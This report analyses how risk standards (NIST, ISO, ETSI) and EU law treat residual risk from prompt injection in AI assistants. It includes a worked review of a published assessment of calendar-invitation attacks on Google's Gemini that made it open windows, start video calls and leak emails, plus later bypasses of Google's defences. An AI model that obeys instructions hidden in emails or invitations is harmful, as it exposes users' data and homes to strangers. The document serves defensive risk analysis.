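| Time from a credible alert to shutdown | One hour | Change the on-call arrangements and rehearse again |
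| Time staff can handle the mail themselves | Five days | Restore a version that can only summarise |

The file limit and the shutdown time are easier to enforce than the expected loss because the company can observe them directly. Some successful attacks will leave no obvious trace, and the company may not learn of a leak until a customer complains, so an empty incident log doesn't show that none of the loss budget has been used. The company should also consider test results and suspicious tool calls, and shut the assistant down when these indicate a new attack, even if nobody has reported a loss.

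NIST's guide to estimating cybersecurity risk, IR 8286A, offers some help with the form of such a budget. It pairs broad statements of risk appetite with specific statements of tolerance. In one example, a retailer wants few interruptions to its customer websites, so its regional managers may accept outages of up to two hours that affect at most 5% of customers. The company could write its limit on files in the same way. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft of 22 October, explains how organisations can use risk registers to bring technology risks into an enterprise-wide risk profile that senior leaders oversee. Those leaders could then compare the assistant's £10,000 with the company's other risks. For recovery, NIST plans to adapt its incident-response guide to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road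 Map*.

The company must still choose the £10,000 figure itself. The AI RMF calls for it to determine and document its tolerance, and the Profile calls for it to keep that statement up to date, but neither explains how to derive the amount. No outside body could calculate it without knowing the company's finances and the value of the assistant. NIST could, however, recommend a procedure in which the company finds the largest loss that it and its customers could absorb, limits permissions accordingly, and checks what happens if the attack success rate jumps.

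### Can an organisation accept any risk?

An organisation can follow all these documents and still deploy a dangerous system, by setting a high risk tolerance, considering every outcome and recording the residual risk. A company has a financial reason to do this if it expects its customers to bear most of the losses. Where the documents are voluntary, they cannot prevent it, and their flexibility allows the company to describe the result as good practice.

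Defenders of this flexibility usually argue that acceptable risk depends on context, and the email assistant example supports them. If NIST had set a maximum attack success rate of 1% for all assistants, the limit would have ruled out the summarising assistant in the earlier comparison and allowed the one with full access, even though that assistant's expected loss is about 20 times as large. Megas and colleagues note more generally that a mitigation's trade-offs vary between environments.

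However, this argues only against a universal number, which the critic doesn't need. NIST could leave the figure open and still call on every organisation to count losses to outsiders, name the person who accepts the remaining risk, and state in advance the conditions under which it would switch the system off. None of these steps depends much on whether the system reads email or balances a power grid. The AI RMF already covers part of the last step by calling for mechanisms to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

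Federal agencies already work under a stricter rule on accepting risk. Under control CA-06 in SP 800-53, a senior official must authorise a system before it operates, and by doing so accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. This scope is wider than that of ISO 31000, which deals with risk to an organisation's own objectives. The official can still accept a large risk, but is accountable for harm to outsiders too, and an inspector or congressional committee knows whom to ask about it.

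A private company answers to no such official unless a contract requires one. Outside pressure may partly make up for this. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use the Profile, though it isn't binding, to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A court could then ask why a company had never included its email assistant in its statement of risk tolerance.

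This pressure would have less effect on how much risk a company accepted. A plaintiff could show that the company had skipped a step, but could not point to a figure in the Profile that it had exceeded. The prospect of a lawsuit might also make companies write less. A frank entry under MANAGE 1.4 would help the next risk owner, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it after a leak. To avoid this, a company might write only one vague sentence about the limits of AI, which no NIST document would prevent.

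## The EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The ISO and NIST documents let a company decide how much risk to bear, but two European Union laws limit that choice for firms that sell AI systems or connected software in the EU. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows a high-risk AI system on the market only if its residual risk is acceptable. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Neither law defines "acceptable" or "known", and it is unclear how either word applies to prompt injection.

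### Product safety and organisational risk

Both laws draw on product safety regulation, which treats risk differently from standards written for organisations. ISO 31000 starts from the organisation's own objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. A manufacturer that follows Guide 51 has to consider how its product could harm anyone exposed to it.

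The two approaches also differ on what counts as dealing with a risk. Suppose the company with the email assistant expects to lose £36,500 a year to attacks and buys insurance that repays 90% of its losses. In ISO 31000's terms, the company has shared the risk, and its expected loss falls to £3,650 a year plus the premium. Guide 51 uses the term "risk reduction", and the insurance does not reduce the risk to customers, because the assistant leaks as many of their files as before.

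Manufacturers accept some risk because no product is perfectly safe, but they have to justify it by its effect on the people exposed. Safety engineers often do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that aircraft are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. A safety case for an AI assistant would therefore include the limits on what the assistant can do as well as its record of withstanding attacks. Feakins and colleagues also note that safety cases and security cases developed separately. One reason for caution in borrowing the method is that attackers, unlike metal fatigue, look for ways around safeguards.

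### "Acceptable" risk in Article 9 of the AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. It lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the CV-screening system in David C's example would normally be high-risk. An assistant that handles a company's general mail normally isn't, but it could become high-risk if the company used it to rank job applications.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system that runs throughout a high-risk AI system's life. The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed when this duty applies but not its wording. Article 9(5), as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must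 also apply controls to the risks it cannot eliminate, and give operators information and, where appropriate, training.

The phrase "is judged" does not specify who judges the residual risk. Because the duty falls on the developer, the developer judges first. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, it also carries out its own conformity assessment without an outside body. This resembles the risk owner's acceptance under ISO/IEC 27001, except that a national authority can later demand the documentation, disagree with the judgement and order the system off the market.

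The Act doesn't give these judges a figure or a method. The closest it comes is Article 9(8), which requires the developer to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A maximum attack success rate could be one such threshold, but the developer would choose both the rate and the attacks. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the Act's safeguards need further guidance and delegated acts to stay effective as the technology changes.

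A recruiter could replace free-text CVs with a form of fixed fields and score the answers with conventional software, which would remove both the hidden instruction and the language model. Read strictly, the phrase "as far as technically feasible" in Article 9(5) might require this. But Article 9(5) accepts reducing risks as well as eliminating them, and Article 9(4) refers to an appropriate balance between measures, so a developer can argue that it may keep the model and limit its influence on the decision. Article 9 does not specify how much influence is too much.

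The Act is clearer about whom the judgement should protect, because Article 9 covers risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 50 interviews, 40 of them hide instructions in their CVs, and the trick works for one in ten. Four unsuitable candidates then get interviews in place of four better ones, who never learn why they missed out. The employer wastes a few hours, a risk it could sensibly accept if it were the only one affected. Lawyers could dispute whether losing one interview to a cheat harms a fundamental right, but the developer has to assess the risk to the candidates, not the employer. The employer's trade secrets fall outside Article 9 unless their loss also harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

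Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. The duty still covers prompt injection, because a developer can mitigate it, though not eliminate it. The developer also can't easily dismiss the hidden instruction as misuse by somebody else, because the recruiter is using the system exactly as intended when it reads the CV.

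### Attacks covered by Article 15

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. For weaknesses specific to AI, the developer's technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

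Article 15(5) covers prompt injection, although its list of attacks doesn't name it. An instruction hidden in a CV is an input designed to make the model err, and also an outsider's attempt to alter the output. The article lists detecting, responding to and controlling attacks as well as preventing them, which would be unnecessary if a developer could only comply by preventing every attack. Like ETSI's requirement that systems "withstand" attack, it therefore makes most sense as a duty to make attacks rarer and limit their effects. It requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so compliance again depends on the developer's judgement under Article 9.

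The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations falls into this category. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Protecting a model from theft does little to stop it from following malicious instructions in an email, so a developer could meet the cybersecurity duty even if the model is vulnerable to such attacks. Article 53 is more useful to firms that build on such a model, because it entitles them to documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations.

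### Which email assistants the CRA covers

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, the firm that markets the product under its own name. According to *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, a business that builds someone else's AI model into its own product is the manufacturer, whether it rents the model or uses an open one.

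A product also includes remote data processing that it needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the remote software or is responsible for it. A mail program on a laptop may therefore bring part of a data centre into the law's scope. However, Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the Commission's final guidance excludes software that customers only access remotely, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives much the same reading.

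| How the company gets its email assistant | Does the CRA apply? |
|---|---|
| Its own engineers build it for its staff | Not to the company, which supplies no product to anyone |
| A vendor sells an installed mail program and runs the model with its own software | Yes, to the program and to the remote software it needs |
| A vendor sells an installed mail program that calls another firm's model | Yes, to the program; generally not to the other firm's service |
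| Staff open the assistant on a vendor's website | Usually not, though other EU security rules may bind the vendor |

Forkast reads the CRA more broadly, as covering AI agents and the servers that run models, and counts prompt injection among the threats that manufacturers may have to report. The law firms' accounts of the final guidance are a better basis for planning, at least for hosted services. Their reading has an odd result for customers, since an installed assistant and a hosted one could expose the same files to an attack through the same email, but only the installed one would have to meet the CRA's requirements.

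### The rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The manufacturer first assesses the cybersecurity risks of its product, taking into account the intended purpose, the foreseeable uses and how long people will use it. Based on this assessment, and "where applicable", Annex I requires the manufacturer to market the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The same list also includes requirements to protect data and commands from manipulation, limit the ways an attacker could get in, and reduce the impact of incidents.

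The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", so one that can be exploited only in a laboratory doesn't count. The CRA doesn't define "known", but a draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), dated 3 March, treats an exploitable vulnerability as known when a public vulnerability database lists it. It may also be known if a researcher has reported it privately, if the manufacturer's own tests have found it, or if reliable media have reported it prominently. Under the draft, the manufacturer may take a limited time to check whether the report is true and applies to its product.

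The draft also contains the clearest official statement on residual risk. According to the draft, nobody can eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely, but that does not allow a manufacturer to accept any risk it likes. The product may go on sale only if the manufacturer has dealt with the remaining risks well enough to meet the essential requirements. The manufacturer cannot transfer the risk to users or use a warning to make up for a poor design. If no available measure is adequate, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

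The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) reports that under the final text, cost, commercial strategy and the manufacturer's appetite for risk do not by themselves justify leaving a known vulnerability unaddressed. This departs from the standards for organisations. Under EN 304 223, the company with the email assistant could decline a £20,000 safeguard because its customers would receive most of the benefit, but a manufacturer that needed the safeguard to meet the CRA's requirements could not decline it for that reason.

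The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But Jones Day expects national authorities to consult the guidance to interpret the law consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). On 1 September, Freshfields noted that formal adoption was still pending the other language versions.

### Is prompt injection a known exploitable vulnerability?

Suppose a vendor wants to sell the email assistant as an installed program that can search files and send mail. The vendor knows that some emails will make the model follow a stranger's instructions.

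The wording alone counts against the vendor. "Susceptibility" describes the weakness almost exactly, and anyone with an employee's address can try to exploit it under practical operational conditions. The vendor can hardly claim ignorance, since the NCSC has published a warning and model developers publish the success rates of attacks on their own models. Nor can a vendor stay ignorant by avoiding tests, because the law requires effective and regular ones.

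If susceptibility alone is enough, no vendor could lawfully sell an installed program in which a current language model reads outside text, however little the program lets the model do. The EU's legislators probably didn't intend that. In recital 51 of the CRA, they expect manufacturers of high-risk AI products to take "data poisoning or adversarial attacks" into account in their risk assessments. Assessing such a risk would have little point if its existence alone kept the product off the market.

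The vendor can also rely on the phrases "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Recital 55 allows a manufacturer to explain why a requirement is incompatible with the nature of its product and to address the risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users. The recital's example is a product that has to follow an old interoperability standard. A vendor might argue that obeying text is likewise in the nature of a language model, but that is a much broader problem. The draft guidance also doesn't allow manufacturers to inform users instead of securing the product. Restricting the assistant to internal mail would fit the recital better than warning users.

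The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) proposed that good vulnerability handling should count as mitigation where a manufacturer cannot remotely update products to fix known exploitable vulnerabilities before they go on sale. The proposal concerned products waiting for a patch. Extending it to weaknesses for which no patch is expected would largely defeat the Act's requirement that products be sold without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

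Under a more workable reading, the test is whether an attacker's text could practically lead to a harmful result in the product as a whole. That depends on factors including the model's susceptibility and the program's permissions.

| What the vendor knows | Likely position under this reading |
|---|---|
| The model sometimes follows instructions in documents | A known vulnerability; whether it is exploitable depends on the program around the model |
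| A test email makes the assistant send customer files to an outside address | A known exploitable vulnerability; the vendor should close the route before sale |
| The same email fails because the program refuses unapproved addresses | The vendor has closed this route; leaks to approved addresses and false summaries remain to be assessed |
| Some untried wording may open another route | Not yet a known vulnerability of its own, but a risk the assessment should cover |

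This reading gives effect to the phrase "practical operational conditions", and vendors benefit under it from limiting what a deceived model can do. But an attacker who falsifies a summary has still used the weakness effectively, even if the assistant can't send anything, so nearly every assistant that reads outside mail keeps some known route to harm. For those routes, the vendor has to rely on the risk assessment and argue that the likelihood and damage are low enough. A court could also prefer the literal reading. The March draft leaves the relationship between the CRA and the AI Act to possible further guidance, so vendors have to work from the general rules for now.

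Language models' general susceptibility to prompt injection probably doesn't bar a product from sale by itself, but a demonstrated way to steal files through that particular product probably does. A vendor would be unwise to ship a product with such a flaw on the theory that all prompt injection is unavoidable.

### Handling and reporting after the sale

After the sale, the manufacturer must address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay, in relation to the risks they pose. This duty lasts for a support period of at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time. For prompt injection, the manufacturer would have to keep mitigating the problem throughout that period, adding filters and tightening permissions as attackers find new routes.

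Freshfields also describes a playbook from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which lets manufacturers fix a vulnerability at once, mitigate it, accept it for a defined period, or defer the fix with a documented reason. Each decision needs an owner and a review date, and the manufacturer tracks the risk until a release fixes it. An entry for the email assistant's general weakness would stay open for as long as the product used a current language model, so the review date would be the useful part of the entry.

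When a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must also tell whoever makes or maintains that component. The draft guidance limits this duty to faults in the component itself and only encourages manufacturers to report problems that integration reveals. CMS attributes indirect prompt injection to the way a commercial model is integrated, typically not to the model itself. David C attributes the underlying weakness to the way the model processes text. Both can be right about different parts of the attack, but whether the manufacturer must report it could depend on which part an authority emphasises. Telling the model's developer in either case is safer.

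Vendors have a separate duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has exploited in a system without its owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on a test account doesn't qualify, and neither does a failed attempt. If a vendor learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a hidden instruction has made a customer's assistant send files to a thief, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, both to ENISA and to the designated national incident-response team. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so the vendor can submit it before the vulnerability is completely fixed.

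The CRA doesn't specify whether a second attacker who words a prompt injection differently has exploited the same vulnerability or a new one. If every wording counted as new, the vendor could be sending notices every week, but if all prompt injection counted as one vulnerability, a single notice might cover the product for years and give the authorities very little information. The vendor could again sensibly count vulnerabilities by route, sending a new notice when attackers reach a different tool or kind of data.

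According to Jones Day, the reporting duty also covers products that manufacturers put on the market before the rest of the CRA applies. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) reports that ENISA's platform for these notices is open. CMS puts the maximum fine for breaches at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

### How the two laws fit together

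Some products, such as an installed recruitment program that uses AI to rank candidates, fall under both laws. Under Article 12 of the CRA, such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies two conditions. The product and the manufacturer's processes must meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

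The shortcut doesn't cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. It also doesn't change Article 9, so the recruitment firm would still have to judge whether the remaining risk to candidates was acceptable. Recital 51 brings fundamental rights into the CRA assessment where they are relevant, so a firm could not complete it by considering only stolen data and broken servers.

The AI Act normally sets the assessment procedure. The exception is a high-risk AI system that the AI Act would let the developer assess internally but that the CRA lists as an important or critical product, such as a browser, password manager or smart home assistant. In that case, the CRA's own procedures apply to the cybersecurity part of the assessment.

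### Dates and harmonised standards

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The CRA's timetable did not change.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| CRA: reporting | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
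| CRA: remaining duties, including the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products under existing EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

Liability rules will affect some vendors sooner. Freshfields explains that the revised Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, and that a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by its failure to supply a security update it could have supplied. If an available update would have blocked the route an attacker used, it wouldn't help the vendor of an AI product much to argue that no update would have eliminated prompt injection.

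Harmonised standards could eventually make "acceptable" more definite. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their drafts include prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. Both were unfinished when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the delay to the standards was one of its reasons for postponing the duties. Complying with either draft does not give a developer the presumption.

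EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status either. ETSI adopted it as a European Standard, but that alone creates no presumption of conformity under any law, and the Estonian catalogue entry doesn't link it to any directive or regulation. Where a manufacturer hasn't applied harmonised standards, the CRA requires its technical documentation to describe the solutions it chose and list other relevant technical specifications. A vendor could still list EN 304 223 there as evidence, along with its own test results and the limits on the assistant's permissions, but would have to persuade the authority that they were enough.

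## A formal risk assessment of Google's Gemini assistants

A vendor needs a way to rate its product's remaining risk before it can persuade an authority that the risk is acceptable. Security engineers often use a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which they list the possible attacks, rate the likelihood and impact of each, and repeat the ratings with controls in place. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) applies this approach to indirect prompt injection against Google's Gemini assistants, using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

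The assessment covers the Gemini web and mobile apps and Google Assistant as they worked in early 2025. It addresses the risk to private individuals who use them for email, meetings and home devices. Nassi and colleagues rated most of the attacks as high risk or worse, a finding that is better supported than their calculation that controls could reduce all of them to medium or below.

### Fourteen attacks through one weakness

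The attacker needs only the victim's email address. They send an email or a calendar invitation, or share a document, with instructions hidden in its title. When the victim asks Gemini about the week's meetings, the model reads the attacker's title along with the others.

Gemini divides its work between a central model, called the orchestrator, and specialised agents for the calendar, the home and so on. Google already allowed only the orchestrator to start agents and prevented agents from seeing each other's working text. But the calendar agent has to pass its answer to the orchestrator, and that answer included the attacker's instructions. The orchestrator then started other agents on the attacker's behalf. On Android phones, it could also open other apps, including Zoom and the web browser.

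| Scenario | Impact | Rating before controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, spreading a worm by email | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, switching on the boiler, switching the lights, locating the user | Moderate | High | Low |
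| Spam, changing the calendar, downloading a file | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, are rated high or worse. Nassi and colleagues give 73%, which matches 11 of 15, probably because their table lists the video attack twice. The table's last row also contains an error, since their text calls the impact of disinformation minor, which would make the risk medium before controls.

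The evidence behind the 14 scenarios varies. The researchers opened real windows and started a real video call, using their own accounts. They relied on earlier work by Johann Rehberger for disinformation, and they present phishing and the worm as extensions of the spam and email attacks. The worm still gets the same likelihood score as switching on a light, although it has to steal contacts and then succeed again on other people's assistants.

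### Rating the attack on the windows

Nassi and colleagues calculate likelihood by scoring six factors from 0 to 3 and taking the average. A higher score means an easier attack.

| Factor | Meaning of 3 | Meaning of 0 | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools available only to threat actors, such as spyware | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | Minor understanding of computers | Several experts | 2 | 1 |
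| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Public information | How the assistant is implemented | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of at least 2.4 counts as "very likely", at least 1.8 as "likely", at least 1.2 as "moderately likely" and at least 0.6 as "unlikely". Anything lower is "very unlikely". The attack on the windows is therefore very likely before controls and unlikely after them.

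The method sets the overall impact to the worst of four scores. Opening the windows costs the user nothing, so the financial impact is negligible. The operational impact is minor because the user can close them again. The safety impact is severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact is critical because somebody could photograph the user at home. The overall impact is therefore critical, but this depends on a broad interpretation of the privacy scale, which reserves "critical" for stolen sensitive data and live recording. Without the privacy score, the overall impact would be severe.

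A matrix combines the two results:

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

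A very likely attack with critical impact is a critical risk, and an unlikely one is a medium risk.

Changing one score by a single point would affect the two results differently. Before controls, taking a point off any factor would lower the average to 2.33 and make the attack "likely". The risk would drop from critical to very high, and all ten of the worst scenarios would still be high or above. After controls, adding a point would raise the average from 1.17 to 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and return the risk from medium to high. The other five medium risks would also rise to high, because Nassi and colleagues give every type of attack the same six scores after controls. An assessor could add that point by judging that an attacker needs only a single server instead of a cluster of graphics processors.

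### Scoring likelihood without a history of attacks

The likelihood score, which Nassi and colleagues also call "practicality", measures how easy an attack is. None of its six factors measures how often anyone has tried the attack or how often it works, so an invitation that opens the windows once in 100 attempts scores the same as one that opens them every time. The score also leaves out the attacker's alternatives. Most burglars would probably find it easier to break a window than to open it with a calendar invitation.

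The ease of an attack is still a reasonable basis for estimating its likelihood when there is little history to count. Nassi and colleagues think companies underestimate these attacks partly because so few have occurred outside research. The small number of real attacks is little reassurance when one takes a laptop and less than a day. But a "very likely" rating based on ease means that many people could carry out the attack, and a risk owner who reads it as a forecast for the coming year will be misled.

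Averaging also lets high scores offset a requirement that hardly anybody could meet. An attack that requires the assistant's confidential implementation details scores 0 for knowledge, but if it scores 3 on everything else, its average is 2.5, the same as the attack on the windows.

A public record of incidents is beginning to form. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026), which covers a flaw that the security firm Miggo found. Such entries help assessors see what is possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating frequency because the number of reported flaws depends on how hard researchers look for them.

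### One weakness and a changing set of tools

Conventional assessments work best when each row of the table describes a separate problem with its own remedy. However, all 14 Gemini scenarios begin with the same weakness, and 13 of them have the same likelihood score. The proportion of high risks therefore depends partly on how the assessor divides up the consequences, which does not affect how safe users are. Merging the boiler and the lights, which have identical ratings, would make the proportion nine of 13, or 69%. Adding five more household appliances with the same rating would make it 15 of 19, or 79%.

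Because the attacks share a weakness, someone who can steal a user's emails through an invitation can probably locate the user too. A company that treated the rows as independent when adding up its exposure would therefore underestimate the chance of several losses at once.

The consequences of an attack depend on what the user has connected to the assistant. The windows attack is impossible in a home without motorised windows, and the attacks through other apps don't work on an iPhone. Installing a smart lock changes the risk even if the model and the attacker's skills stay the same. The same would happen if the company with the email assistant connected it to the payments system. The rating in the register would then be out of date, because it was made when the assistant was less dangerous.

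### Were the lower ratings tested?

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. They write that the defences Google later described were at that time either ineffective or not yet in place. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five: classifiers that look for malicious instructions, reminders to the model to keep to the user's task, removal of suspicious links, requests for the user's confirmation, and notices telling users that Google has stopped an attack. In a statement dated 26 June, printed in the researchers' paper, Google said it had strengthened the confirmations, link checks and classifiers. Google also said it had rerun the original attacks, with many variations, and was satisfied that the defences worked, but it gave no success rates.

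The lower ratings do not come from those tests. Nassi and colleagues calculated them for a set of controls that they proposed themselves:

- keeping each agent's working text separate from the others'
- limiting how many agents or tools one request can start without confirmation
- checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside material
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without that material

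They then judged that an attacker would need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of processors, details of the guardrails and several months to get past all five controls. These are plausible guesses, but the paper reports no attempt to defeat the controls together. The first control is also close to what Gemini already had when the attacks succeeded, since its agents shared only their output with the orchestrator.

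All of the improvement comes from lower likelihood. The impact of every scenario stays the same because Nassi and colleagues wanted to keep the assistants' functions, so they did not count removing permissions as a mitigation. In this matrix, a risk with critical impact is always rated at least low, however good the filters are. A user can eliminate the window risk by disconnecting the windows from the assistant.

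Later attacks suggest that Google's defences could still be bypassed. In August 2025, about two months after Google's statement, the security firm SafeBreach, where one of the paper's three authors works, reported another attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, it got past Google's safeguards through ordinary message notifications and again reached home devices and Zoom calls. Google patched the flaw in mid-November. In an attack by Miggo, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, an invitation led Gemini to copy a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event that the attacker could read. The instruction looked like something a user might ask for, so a fixed rule that searched for odd characters or commands would probably have missed it. Google has fixed that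 flaw too.

These cases show that nobody should have taken the medium ratings as a description of Gemini in late 2025. They do not refute the ratings, because Google may never have deployed all the controls that Nassi and colleagues assumed, and SafeBreach's researchers are experts.

Google's later account is more cautious. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". His team at Google catalogues each new attack, generates variations on it, retrains the defences, and measures attacks with and without each defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of the model. Such measurements could replace the guesses in the likelihood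 table, but Gavish does not publish any, so a customer can't use them to check a rating.

### Singapore's assessment by capability

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) deal with the changing set of tools more directly in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They developed the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. An assessor starts with what the agent can do on its own, such as run code, search the internet or send official messages. Several products may provide the same capability, so the assessment doesn't have to change whenever a team swaps one search tool for another. Adding a new capability, however, brings in a new set of risks.

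The framework also covers an agent's components, such as its model and memory, and its design, such as its access controls. For each risk, the register lists the source, the type of failure and the resulting harm. Assessors rate each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, and risks that reach the minimum scores the organisation has set for both need controls.

Khoo and colleagues assess a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports. They give prompt injection through malicious websites an impact of 4, because the harm can spread beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. They give it a likelihood of 5, because attackers need no access to the system and there are several real cases. The imaginary company requires controls for any risk with an impact of at least 3 and a likelihood of at least 4, so this risk needs them. Of the 38 risks that apply to the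 agent, ten meet both minimums, and they lead to 17 controls. A second agent, which writes and deploys web apps, has 48 applicable risks. Twenty-five need controls, partly because the company sets a lower minimum for likelihood.

These likelihood scores are also judgements. The minimums would remove a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 3 from the research agent's list before anyone had considered controls. A company could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood.

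After choosing controls, the organisation assesses residual risk as a separate step and adds further measures if too much remains. Khoo and colleagues expect the residual risk to be significant, often because guardrails trained on old attacks may miss new ones, or because capabilities can be more dangerous in combination. For example, the email assistant's file search and outgoing mail are more dangerous together, and an assessor who rated them separately would have to account for the combined risk at this step, without a formula from the framework.

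Nassi and colleagues also reassess risk after controls, but they stop at the new rating. The ARC framework adds a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although its main text does not specify who decides or for how long. Singapore's national guidance for organisations that deploy agents goes a little further. LatticeFlow, a vendor of AI assessment tools, summarises one of the guidance's steps as evaluating and formally accepting residual risk. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) emphasised that humans are ultimately accountable when the government launched the guidance on 22 January 2026. Apolitical's *Singapore’s governance framework for agentic AI* notes that the guidance refers readers to ARC for sample controls.

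### Who accepts the remainder

Private Gemini users are not shown a risk rating or asked to formally accept the remaining risk. Google decides which defences are good enough, and users can only choose which apps and devices to connect. Nassi and colleagues advise users to review those permissions, but they also say most users can't be expected to understand the consequences.

The risk owner who accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to switch the assistant off, and should not come from the security team, which would be judging its own controls. The larger the worst-case loss, the more senior the risk owner should be. Suppose the head of the department that uses the email assistant can approve spending of up to £25,000. A director would then have to accept the risk of a £50,000 loss, but the limit of 20 files per email reduces the loss to £10,000, so the head of department can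 sign.

The signed record might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Risk accepted | An outsider's email leads the assistant to send customer files to an approved but wrong address |
| Largest expected loss from one attack | £10,000, including customers' losses |
| Capabilities covered | Reading mail, searching the customer-service folder, sending to approved addresses |
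| Tested evidence | Model version, date, methods of attack, attempts and successes |
| Judgements | Each score that rests on opinion, who gave it, and whether one point more would change the rating |
| Objections | Any from the security or data protection staff, in their own words |
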